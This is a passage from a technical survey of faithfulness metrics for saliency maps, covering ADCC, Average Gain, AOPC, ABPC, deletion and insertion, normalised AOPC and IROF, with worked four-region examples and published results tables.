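The same property gives Fake-CAM a very low score. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and Fake-CAM darkens one of them, so $1-K$ is 1/50,176. Its reciprocal, 50,176, is far larger than the other two reciprocals, which are both about 1. The score is therefore 3/50,178, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01 that Poppi and colleagues report.

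### Problems with ADCC

Coherency does not measure faithfulness. Fake-CAM has a coherency of 100% because it produces the same map whatever the input, and any method that ignores the image would do equally well. Fake-CAM scores badly on complexity, but a method that always draws the same small disc in the middle of the picture would not. Suppose the disc covers 25% of the image and the Average Drop is 40%, which is conceivable for photographs with a centred object. ADCC would then be 75.0%, far above Grad-CAM's 53.5% on VGG-16.

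Complexity also penalises accurate maps of large objects. If an object fills 80% of the picture and the classifier uses all of it, a map that marks exactly this area, with full coherency and no drop, gets an ADCC of 42.9%. For an object that fills 20%, an equally accurate map gets 92.3%. Average ADCC scores therefore depend on the size of the objects in a dataset.

In the four-region example, suppose that each region covers a quarter of the image and that coherency is 100% throughout.

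| Regions kept | Average Drop (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A (P and Q) | 22.2% | 82.9% |
| A and C (P) | 5.6% | 73.9% |
| A and B (Q) | 11.1% | 72.7% |
| A, B and C (P and Q) | 0% | 50.0% |
| all four | 0% | 0% |

Average Drop is best for maps that keep three or four regions, and ADCC is best for a map that keeps one. But the classifier reaches its full confidence of 0.90 only when the head, the body and the leash are all visible. A map that marks all three is more complete than one that marks only the head, yet it scores much lower on ADCC.

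How much compactness should count against lost confidence is a matter of choice, and ADCC weights its three parts equally. The consequences appear in the results for ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet:

| Network and method | Average Drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| VGG-16, Score-CAM | 26.13 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 82.80 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
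| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 8.61 | 98.12 | 42.05 | 78.14 |
| ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM | 28.06 | 82.72 | 25.57 | 76.09 |
| ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM | 7.20 | 98.00 | 46.86 | 75.38 |
| ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM | 24.12 | 82.94 | 25.45 | 77.62 |
| ResNeXt-101, Score-CAM | 5.37 | 97.03 | 46.83 | 75.60 |

On both ResNeXt networks, Score-CAM loses about a quarter as much confidence as Grad-CAM and has higher coherency, but Grad-CAM scores higher on ADCC because its maps are darker. Score-CAM does better on both networks on insertion and deletion, which use only the order of the pixels. Grad-CAM's lead also depends on ADCC weighting its terms equally. If the confidence term counted twice, Score-CAM would lead by 79.1 to 75.0 on ResNeXt-50 and 79.6 to 77.2 on ResNeXt-101.

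ADCC is still used, sometimes in a modified form. *JAFAR* presents a method for enlarging feature maps to image size and compares it with other methods by computing Grad-CAM on the enlarged features. The test used a vision transformer and 2,000 ImageNet images. For Average Drop, *JAFAR* shows every pixel with a positive saliency value at full brightness and hides the rest. It measures Complexity as the share of pixels above zero instead of the average value, so Complexity matches the area shown to the classifier.

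SAPA, an older enlargement method, had the lowest Average Drop, at 8.5% against 17.4% for JAFAR. But SAPA's maps left 69.6% of the image visible, compared with 44.1% for JAFAR's, and JAFAR had the better ADCC score, 73.3 to 55.4. LiFT's maps left only 9.4% of the image visible, and they had an Average Drop of 66.9% and an ADCC of 53.0. In this comparison, ADCC gave poor scores to maps that showed too much or too little of the image, as its designers intended.

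### Score-CAM and circular evidence

Limiting area does not remove the advantage that Score-CAM gets from using masked images to build its maps. The method enlarges each feature map to image size, scales it to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by the result, $H_k$. It then runs the classifier $f$ on the masked image and subtracts the output for a blank image $I_b$. A softmax over all feature maps turns these differences into weights:

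$$S_k = f_c(I \circ H_k) - f_c(I_b), \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The output for the blank image is the same for every $k$, so it cancels in the softmax, and only the outputs on the masked images determine the weights. Average Drop also uses the output on a masked image, but it masks the image with the finished map instead of a single feature map. Wang and colleagues describe Average Drop and Increase in Confidence as similar concepts.

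They chose this design because Grad-CAM's weights can fail to match how much each feature map raises the classifier's output. In one example, they masked an image with three feature maps that Grad-CAM had weighted 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and the map with the highest weight raised the output least. Using confidence on a masked image to build the saliency map is sensible if that confidence is a sound measure of importance. But a low Average Drop cannot show that it is, because if dimming an image distorts the classifier's output, the distortion affects both the weights and the test.

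In practice the advantage varies. The paper leaves it unclear whether $f_c$ is the raw class score or the confidence. If it is the confidence, the values of $S_k$ differ by at most 1, so the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest and the map is close to a plain average of the feature maps. The combined map can also do poorly even if the individual feature maps did well. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) reports an Average Drop of 74.8% for Score-CAM and 43.0% for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network, and 53.6% and 33.5% on DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

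An automatic search provides more direct evidence of the link between the method and the metric. Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025) wrote a program, described in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, that assembles formulas for CAM weights from simple building blocks and keeps whichever scores best on a chosen metric. They ran it for six hours to minimise Average Drop, using VGG-16 and 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. With only gradients as building blocks, it started from Grad-CAM, which had an Average Drop of 30.4%, and ended at Grad-CAM++, which had 20.5%.

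They then added the weights of Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM to the search. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and weights it by the relative loss of confidence. The search reached Score-CAM, at 16.2%, and then ended at the sum of the two sets of weights, at 15.6%. Both sets measure how the classifier's output changes when part of its input or one of its feature maps is missing.

The same paper tests these methods on insertion and deletion, using ten ImageNet classes. On both VGG-16 and VGG-19, Score-CAM had the best insertion score of the four established methods, and Ablation-CAM had the best deletion score. Score-CAM computes its weights by showing parts of the image, much as insertion does, while Ablation-CAM computes them by taking something away, as deletion does. This suggests that a method benefits most from the metric that resembles how it computes its weights. But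 the results on ResNet-50 are mixed, and Grad-CAM sometimes came first.

### Optimising the map itself, and Average Gain

Opti-CAM goes further and tunes the map for every image. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, start with a weighted sum of feature maps, mask the image with it and run the classifier. They then adjust the weights step by step so that the class score of the masked image becomes as high as possible:

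$$u^* = \arg\max_u f_c\big(I \circ L(u)\big), \qquad L(u) = \mathrm{scale}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k\, A^k\Big)$$

Here $u$ holds one adjustable number per feature map, and "scale" means enlarging the sum to image size and rescaling its values to between 0 and 1. The objective does not penalize area.

Opti-CAM almost eliminates the confidence drop, but Fake-CAM still has a lower one. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues add Average Gain, which expresses the rise in confidence as a share of the largest rise possible:

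$$\text{Average Gain} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, O_i - Y_i)}{1 - Y_i}$$

If confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, or 80%. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 on a second image, that image counts as 0, and the Average Gain is 40%. Fake-CAM hardly changes the image, so it gains almost nothing. These are the results on ResNet-50 and the ImageNet validation set:

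| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Gain (higher is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 1.6 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 17.6 | 44.4 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 68.8 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Average Gain does expose Fake-CAM, but it gives large scores to small rises when confidence is already high, because the denominator is then small. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as 50%, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as 2%. A map can also be faithful without raising confidence. In the four-region example, every map scores 0% on both Average Gain and Increase in Confidence, whether it marks the head or the sky.

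Opti-CAM's large lead is weak evidence that its maps are faithful, because the method maximises the class score of the masked image, which is nearly the same as maximising Average Gain. It does worse than Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on insertion and deletion, which are less closely tied to its objective. Zhang and colleagues object that these two metrics favour small, compact maps, and their Opti-CAM paper describes the method's maps as more spread out. That may explain part of the result, but one would also expect this result if the optimisation had found a good way to dim the image without ranking its regions well.

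Zhang and colleagues also tested how much confidence VGG-16 keeps when it sees only the object or only its surroundings. Showing just the rectangle around the object gave an Average Drop of 67.2%, while showing everything outside it gave 44.0%. They conclude that locating the object and explaining the classifier are different tasks. But VGG-16 may have kept more confidence with the surroundings partly because they left about two and a half times as much of the image visible. The nearly constant Fake-CAM map had 28.5% of its total value inside the rectangle, which suggests that the rectangles cover less than a third of the image on average.

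## AOPC: removing the most relevant regions one after another

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average decrease in a classifier's output as the regions of an image are removed one after another, starting with the region with the highest saliency. It is a removal test, so a higher score is better. AOPC uses only the saliency map's ranking of the regions, so the trick behind Fake-CAM's low Average Drop does not work on it.

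### From flipped pixels to removed regions

The test began with handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP, which passes a classifier's output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. To check whether these shares were meaningful, they flipped pixels in the digit images. The images were almost entirely black and white, coded as 1 and −1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 switched its colour.

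Flipping the pixels with the highest shares first made the score for the correct digit fall sharply, while starting with the pixels whose shares were closest to zero made it fall slowly. Flipping the blank pixels with the highest shares in a 3 turned it into an 8, as one would expect if the gap on the left was part of the evidence for a 3.

A pixel in a photograph has no natural opposite. Bach and colleagues saw this difficulty and noted that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or the fur of a koala. Samek and colleagues therefore replaced the flip with any operation that removes the information in a small region, such as filling it with noise. Their procedure is as follows:

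1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by the saliency map, most relevant first.
2. Run the classifier on the full image $x^{(0)}$ and note its output $f(x^{(0)})$ for the predicted class.
3. Replace the top-ranked region and run the classifier again.
4. Leave that region replaced, replace the next one as well, and continue until $L$ regions are gone.

With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ removals and angle brackets for the average over all images, the score is

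$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

The original output appears in every term, so AOPC equals that output minus the average height of the perturbation curve. A curve that falls early has a low average and so a high AOPC. The term for $k=0$ is always zero, and some later papers leave it out and divide by $L$. This makes every score slightly higher but doesn't change the ranking.

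### Why map Q wins

In the four-region example, AOPC removes the head, the leash, the body and the sky, in that order, with map P. It removes the body before the leash with map Q.

| Regions removed | Confidence with P | Loss with P | Confidence with Q | Loss with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
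| 4 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

$$\text{P: } \frac{0+0.20+0.35+0.88+0.88}{5} = 0.462 \qquad \text{Q: } \frac{0+0.20+0.80+0.88+0.88}{5} = 0.552$$

Q scores better, and the whole difference comes from the second step. Either the head or the body alone is enough for a fairly confident "dog" prediction. P removes the head and then the leash, which leaves the body to support the prediction. Q removes both the head and the body, which leaves only the leash, and that provides almost no support.

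P did better on Average Drop for the same reason. When the head is already visible, the body repeats much of what the head shows, so the leash adds more. Maps therefore score better on AOPC when they rank interchangeable parts together at the top, and better on a keep test when their top-ranked parts complement each other.

### The first comparison of methods

Samek and colleagues used AOPC to compare LRP with two older methods, sensitivity maps and deconvolution. A sensitivity map rates each pixel by how much the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Deconvolution sends the network's activations back to the image through a mirrored network.

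The experiments used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet and two scene datasets, MIT Places and SUN397. One model classified the ImageNet images, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified the images from both scene datasets. Each step replaced a 9-by-9-pixel square with random colours drawn from a uniform distribution. The process stopped after 100 steps, when 15.7% of the image had been replaced, and was run 10 times to even out the effect of the noise.

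LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution and then sensitivity maps. The sensitivity maps did worse than a random order on SUN397, but with the same classifier on MIT Places they did better than random, at least in the early steps. The researchers suggest that SUN397 images differ from those the classifier had trained on, and that this makes its gradients unreliable. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The perturbation test may have the same problem, because its squares of coloured noise are also unlike anything in the training data.

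The methods beat the random order by a much larger margin on ImageNet than on the scenes. According to Samek and colleagues, cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so it matters less which regions are removed first. An AOPC score therefore depends on the type of image as well as the saliency map.

All five researchers had also helped develop LRP. They argue that the test does not favour LRP, because AOPC assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance and does not use LRP's rule for dividing up the output. The experiment included no class activation maps, so it does not show how Grad-CAM or its successors would have performed.

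### The area between the two curves

In an appendix, the same paper runs the procedure in reverse, removing the least relevant regions first. The average gap between the two curves is the area between the perturbation curves, or ABPC:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}) \Big\rangle$$

ABPC is the AOPC in MoRF order minus the AOPC in LeRF order, so higher is better. In the four-region example, this gives 0.462 − 0.226 = 0.236 for P and 0.552 − 0.236 = 0.316 for Q. Q's lead is slightly smaller than it was on MoRF AOPC alone, because P has the lower AOPC in LeRF order, where lower is better. A random order scores about zero on average, since reversing it gives another random order. Any damage that the replacement value does equally in both orders cancels out.

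Samek and colleagues used ABPC to choose a replacement value. With LRP maps on SUN397, blurring a region or filling it with an average colour left the MoRF curve fairly flat, meaning that the network's score changed little. Two kinds of random noise produced much larger gaps between the MoRF and LeRF curves. However, the researchers describe ABPC as a measure of the map, the scoring function and the replacement method together. A large gap does not show which of the three caused it, which makes the choice of replacement value harder to justify.

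Recent papers still use this difference, among them *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025).

### Deletion and insertion

The best-known metrics related to AOPC are deletion and insertion, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced. Both measure the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area is better for deletion, which removes the top-rated pixels first, and a larger one is better for insertion, which restores them first. If deletion and AOPC use the same confidence, steps and replacement value and remove the whole image, they rank maps identically, because deletion measures the area below the curve and AOPC measures the area above it. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls the same kind of area PF-AUC, where PF stands for pixel flipping.

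Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, whereas insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues explain that restoring pixels on a plain background can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. Blur avoids such sharp outlines. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. They write that deletion aims "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This aim is questionable for a test of faithfulness, because a replacement value can fool a classifier even when the removed pixels were unimportant.

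Their results on the ImageNet validation set include Grad-CAM:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

The sliding window method hides one square at a time and records the effect. RISE has the best score in every column, but like Score-CAM, it has the advantage of building its maps from masked images. Grad-CAM scores close to LIME on deletion and needs far fewer runs of the classifier than LIME or RISE.

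Insertion and deletion can disagree about which ranking of regions is better. In the four-region example with the neutral replacement value, P has the better insertion score (0.728 against 0.715) and Q the better deletion score (0.320 against 0.433). No ranking of the four regions beats P on insertion or Q on deletion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders, and proves that this holds for sufficiency (the keep test) and comprehensiveness (the removal test).

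*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states that with the same replacement value, the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area, so a map that is best on one is also best on the other. This does not contradict the point above, because the paper's deletion curve removes the least relevant pixels first and measures the loss instead of the remaining output. The equation therefore means that insertion is LeRF removal in reverse. It does not apply to deletion as Petsiuk and colleagues define it.

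Møller and colleagues also give the condition under which a single ranking can be best at every size: the best set of $n$ pixels must always lie inside the best set of $n+1$. If the best single region were the head but the best pair were the body and the leash, no ranking could be best at both sizes. They then train a network to produce maps with a large insertion area. As with Opti-CAM, their results on other measures are more informative.

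### How many steps to take

Studies differ in how much of the image they remove. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that insertion and deletion usually run through all pixels, but that some studies stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Samek and colleagues stopped early because the order of the irrelevant regions should not matter.

The cut-off affects the result even in the four-region example. P and Q are level after one step, Q leads by 0.150 after two, and its lead falls to 0.090 after all four. The lead shrinks because the later steps add the same losses to both sums while increasing the number we divide by.

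This dilution is much stronger on an image with many irrelevant regions. Suppose we cut the sky into 17 pieces, for a total of 20 regions. Removing all of them now gives P a score of 0.780 and Q a score of 0.802. Both scores are higher and the gap has shrunk to 0.021, even though the classifier is the same and the maps still differ on the same two regions. An image with a lot of empty sky can therefore produce a high AOPC.

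The cut-off can also decide which method scores best if the curves cross. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The curve for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off, so the method would look better with an early cut-off than with a late one.

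*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested saliency maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The area under the full deletion curve was 0.336 for both Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method designed for transformers. Over the first 30% of the steps, Gradient Attention Rollout did better, with an area of 0.110 against 0.117 (lower is better). The confidence intervals overlap, so with 116 test scans the difference may be due to chance. The safest practice is to publish the whole curve, or at least the score at several cut-offs.

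### The scale of the output

The formula works with any output $f$, but the choice affects how much each image counts. An image can contribute at most its original confidence if $f$ is the confidence, but there is no such limit if $f$ is the class score before the softmax. An image whose score falls from 20 to 10 then counts ten times as much as one whose score falls from 2 to 1, although both lost half. Samek and colleagues used the score before the softmax in their comparison of replacement values. IROF divides by the original output, which makes images count more equally.

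Raw scores can also be negative, which is why *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) had to adapt AOPC for a model of brain signals. If a negative output stands for one of two possible answers, removing evidence for that answer raises the output towards zero. The standard formula counts this rise as a negative loss, so a map would score worse for finding the right evidence.

### What a random order scores

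An AOPC of 0.462 is hard to interpret without a reference point. In the four-region example, the average over all 24 possible orders is 0.362, so P scores 0.100 above chance and Q scores 0.190 above it. Samek and colleagues plotted their results relative to a random order for this reason.

The random baseline depends on the settings. In the breast MRI study, removing patches in random order gave a deletion area of 0.355 with black patches, 0.409 with white ones and 0.512 when the transformer ignored the hidden patches. Grad-CAM's score barely changed between black patches (0.347) and ignored patches (0.336), so it was hardly better than random in the first case and far better in the second. The black patches appear to have damaged the prediction so badly that the order of removal no longer mattered.

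Results also depend on the network. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores from 0.115 to 0.233 for a random order on four networks. A method that hides one patch at a time scored below random on three of them, though by only 0.003 on one.

A random order is also not a fully neutral baseline, because random pixels leave holes all over the picture, whereas a CAM usually removes one compact area. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall in the output to both the loss of the information in the removed pixels and the unnatural look of an image full of isolated pixels. The second cause can make a random order look better than it should. Removing larger regions instead of single pixels reduces this effect. Using the real map, shifted to a random position,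 as the baseline would also reduce it, because the holes would have the same shape.

### Comparing different classifiers

AOPC is harder to interpret when comparing classifiers than when comparing maps for the same classifier, because it also depends on the classifier's confidence. Confidence that starts at 0.9 can fall further than confidence that starts at 0.5. Samek and colleagues tracked AOPC while a network learned to classify the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and found that it rose along with accuracy. They suggest that AOPC might help to judge a network without labelled images, at least among networks of the same design. The maps may have improved during training, but a network usually also becomes more confident as it learns, which could raise AOPC even if the maps stayed the same.

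Petsiuk and colleagues write that their scores are better for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, which they find intuitive because ResNet-50 is the better classifier. Their table supports this only for insertion. On deletion, all four methods score better on VGG-16. This may be because VGG-16 loses confidence more easily whichever part of the image is missing, which would improve its deletion scores and worsen its insertion scores.

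Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that such comparisons can go wrong even if every map is perfect. They define two toy models with four inputs, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

With all inputs present, both models output 1. Each output is a plain sum, so the weights give the true importance of every input, and we can remove the inputs in that order. For $f_1$, the losses are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For $f_2$, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. (These averages leave out the zero for $k=0$.) The explanations are equally faithful, but $f_2$ scores higher because it relies mostly on one input.

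Interactions between inputs have a similar effect. If a model needs only one of two inputs, removing the first doesn't change its output, and the best possible AOPC in their example is 0.60. If it needs both, removing either one eliminates the evidence, and the best possible score is 0.925. A classifier that recognises a dog from either its head or its body will therefore get a lower AOPC than one that needs to see both, however good the maps are.

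### Normalised AOPC

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could reach for a given model and input, and to place the actual score between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

The worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1. The paper's printed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give results between −1 and 0, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest. In the four-region example, the limits are 0.226 and 0.552, so P scores 0.72 and Q scores 1. The average over random orders is 0.42, so a normalised score well above 0 can still be worse than chance.

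*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommended comparing scores with both a random order and the best order found by search. Edin and colleagues later built a metric from such limits and tested it on twelve language models that classify text, with eight methods for rating the words. On Yelp reviews of up to about 12 words, they could try every possible removal order. The highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second.

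Normalising changed the ranking of the models much more than the ranking of the methods. The researchers compared the rankings before and after normalising using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. On longer Yelp reviews, the correlation was 0.87 for models and 0.97 for methods when the most important words were removed first, and 0.47 and 0.97 when the least important were removed first. On news articles, with the most important words removed first, it was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent across all five datasets, but their table doesn't fully support that. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, normalising slightly changed the ranking of the methods but not that of the models when the least important words were removed first.

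For a single input and a single model, normalising can't change which map scores better, because all maps share the same limits. It can still change how methods rank on average over many inputs, since it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Edin and colleagues conclude that researchers can skip normalisation when they only rank methods on one model, though they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. They found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models without normalising, and they suggest that some of those conclusions may need to be re-examined.

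Some differences between models remained after normalising. The best method for rating words scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another, both trained on the same film reviews. The researchers suspect that the second model violates assumptions behind the methods, such as that words contribute independently, but they did not test this.

Computation is a bigger obstacle for images. Trying all orders of $N$ regions takes $N!$ evaluations, so for longer texts the researchers used beam search, which extends only the $B$ most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about $B N^2$ runs of the model. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but the news articles needed 1,000. For an image divided into 14 by 14 regions, the size of a Grad-CAM grid for VGG-16, a beam of 5 would need about 190,000 runs per image, against 196 for ordinary AOPC. Coarser regions would make the search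 feasible. A search over images could also find orders whose masks confuse the classifier, and the upper limit would then reflect the masks more than the content of the image.

*Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) still compares models without such limits. It applies the ordinary AOPC formula to Grad-CAM maps from several deepfake detectors, some of which were trained on data that stayed with separate parties. A detector with less confident predictions could score lower even if its maps were just as faithful.

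*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares four types of network on images of defects. To check whether differences in accuracy explain the results, it keeps only the 140 of 198 images that all four classify correctly. A small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.216, while the other three scored between 0.452 and 0.554. Given the check, accuracy is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the transformer may lose confidence faster than the others whichever pixels are removed, and only a comparison with a random order or with the limits for each network could rule that out.

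## IROF: removing whole image segments

IROF (iterative removal of features) removes the segments of an image one after another, most relevant first, and measures the average share of its original confidence that the classifier loses. Like AOPC, it is a removal test, so a higher score is better. Unlike AOPC, it uses segments that follow the contours in the image instead of a fixed grid, and it divides each image's loss by the original confidence.

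Rieger and Hansen (2020) designed IROF to deal with the similarity of neighbouring pixels. If one brown pixel in a dog's coat turns grey, almost no information is lost, because the pixels around it still show brown fur. The classifier's output barely changes even if it relies on the coat, so the effect of changing a single pixel doesn't reliably show how important the feature is. Samek and colleagues reduced this problem by removing squares of pixels, but a square can straddle the dog's outline and remove some of both the dog and the lawn. A segment should ideally contain only one of the two.

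### How SLIC draws the segments

Rieger and Hansen use SLIC, a segmentation algorithm described by Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. The user chooses the number of segments $k$, and SLIC places $k$ centres on a regular grid. In an image of $N$ pixels, the centres are $S = \sqrt{N/k}$ pixels apart. Each pixel then joins the nearby centre with the smallest distance

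$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, and $m$ sets how much position counts relative to colour. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the two steps repeat about ten times. At the end, SLIC assigns stray pixels that are cut off from their segment to a neighbouring one.

Rieger and Hansen chose 300 segments, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels the centres are about 13 pixels apart and a segment has about 167 pixels. Suppose a pixel lies 3 pixels from a centre whose colour differs from its own by 20, and 13 pixels from a centre of its own colour. With $m$ at its default of 10, the distances are 20.1 and 10, so the pixel joins the centre that is farther away. This is why the boundaries tend to follow visible edges. Increasing $m$ makes the segments more compact but makes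 them fit the edges less closely.

### From segments to a score

The test then runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image $X_n$ and note its output $F(X_n)_y$ for the class $y$.
2. Average the saliency map's values within each of the $L$ segments.
3. Replace the segment with the highest average by the mean colour of the dataset and run the classifier again.
4. Continue in descending order until all segments are gone.
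5. Divide every output by the original one and take the area over the resulting curve.

With $X_n^{(l)}$ for the image after $l$ removals, the curve for image $n$ consists of the values

$$r_n(l) = \frac{F(X_n^{(l)})_y}{F(X_n)_y}, \qquad l = 0, 1, \dots, L$$

IROF is the area over this curve (AOC), averaged over $N$ images:

$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AOC}(r_n)$$

There are several ways to compute the area. With the same averaging as in AOPC, the score for a single image is its AOPC divided by the original confidence. In the four-region example this gives

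$$\text{P: } \frac{0.462}{0.90} = 0.513 \qquad \text{Q: } \frac{0.552}{0.90} = 0.613$$

Q again has the better score because the division changes both scores by the same factor. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024), which also uses IROF, starts the curve after the first removal. That would raise the two scores to 0.642 and 0.767, but the difference is negligible with 300 segments.

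The averaging in step 2 uses absolute values, so strong evidence against the class would count as important. Rieger and Hansen avoided this on ImageNet by keeping only the positive part of each map. They found that this made almost no difference for the methods that also produce negative values.

One image takes 301 runs of the classifier, and 100 images take about 30,000. This is much less computation than the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues needs, which involves training 25 new copies of ResNet-50 for every saliency method. Rieger and Hansen estimate that retraining for all the methods they compared would have taken 241 days on eight graphics processors.

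### What the division changes

Over several images, the division can change which method scores better. Suppose methods M1 and M2 explain the same two images, and the classifier's confidence is 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second.

| | Original confidence | Mean loss, M1 | Mean loss, M2 | Share lost, M1 | Share lost, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.556 | 0.456 |
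| Image 2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Average | | 0.280 (AOPC) | 0.265 (AOPC) | 0.378 (IROF) | 0.428 (IROF) |

M1 is better on AOPC, but M2 is better on IROF because IROF divides by the original confidence, which makes a given loss of confidence count three times as much on the second image as on the first. Images with high confidence dominate the average in AOPC, while IROF gives confident and unconfident predictions equal weight. Either can be reasonable, but IROF, like Average Drop, is unreliable on images where the original confidence is close to zero. Rieger and Hansen used only correctly classified images, which should exclude most of these.

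They write that the division keeps the curve between 0 and 1, which is true only if no removal raises the output above its original value. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out part of a field in an aerial photograph, and the classifier's confidence in "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The ratio would then be 1.1 and the loss negative.

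Rieger and Hansen also expect the division to make curves comparable between networks. It corrects for different starting points, but not for how quickly a network's confidence falls. Edin and colleagues' two toy models both start at an output of 1, so the division would not change their unequal scores.

### The 2020 scores and the edge detector

The original experiments used 100 ImageNet images and five classifiers that were common at the time. Rieger and Hansen compared the saliency methods with two baselines that use no information about the network. One removes segments in random order. The other is a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that gives high values where the image's brightness changes abruptly.

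The table gives the scores in percent. SmoothGrad averages sensitivity maps over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network. The Guided Backprop scores come from *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019), whose figures for the other individual methods match those in the table.

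| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | Inception | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 65.5 | 61.0 | 68.4 | 60.3 | 50.1 |
| Edge detector | 75.6 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
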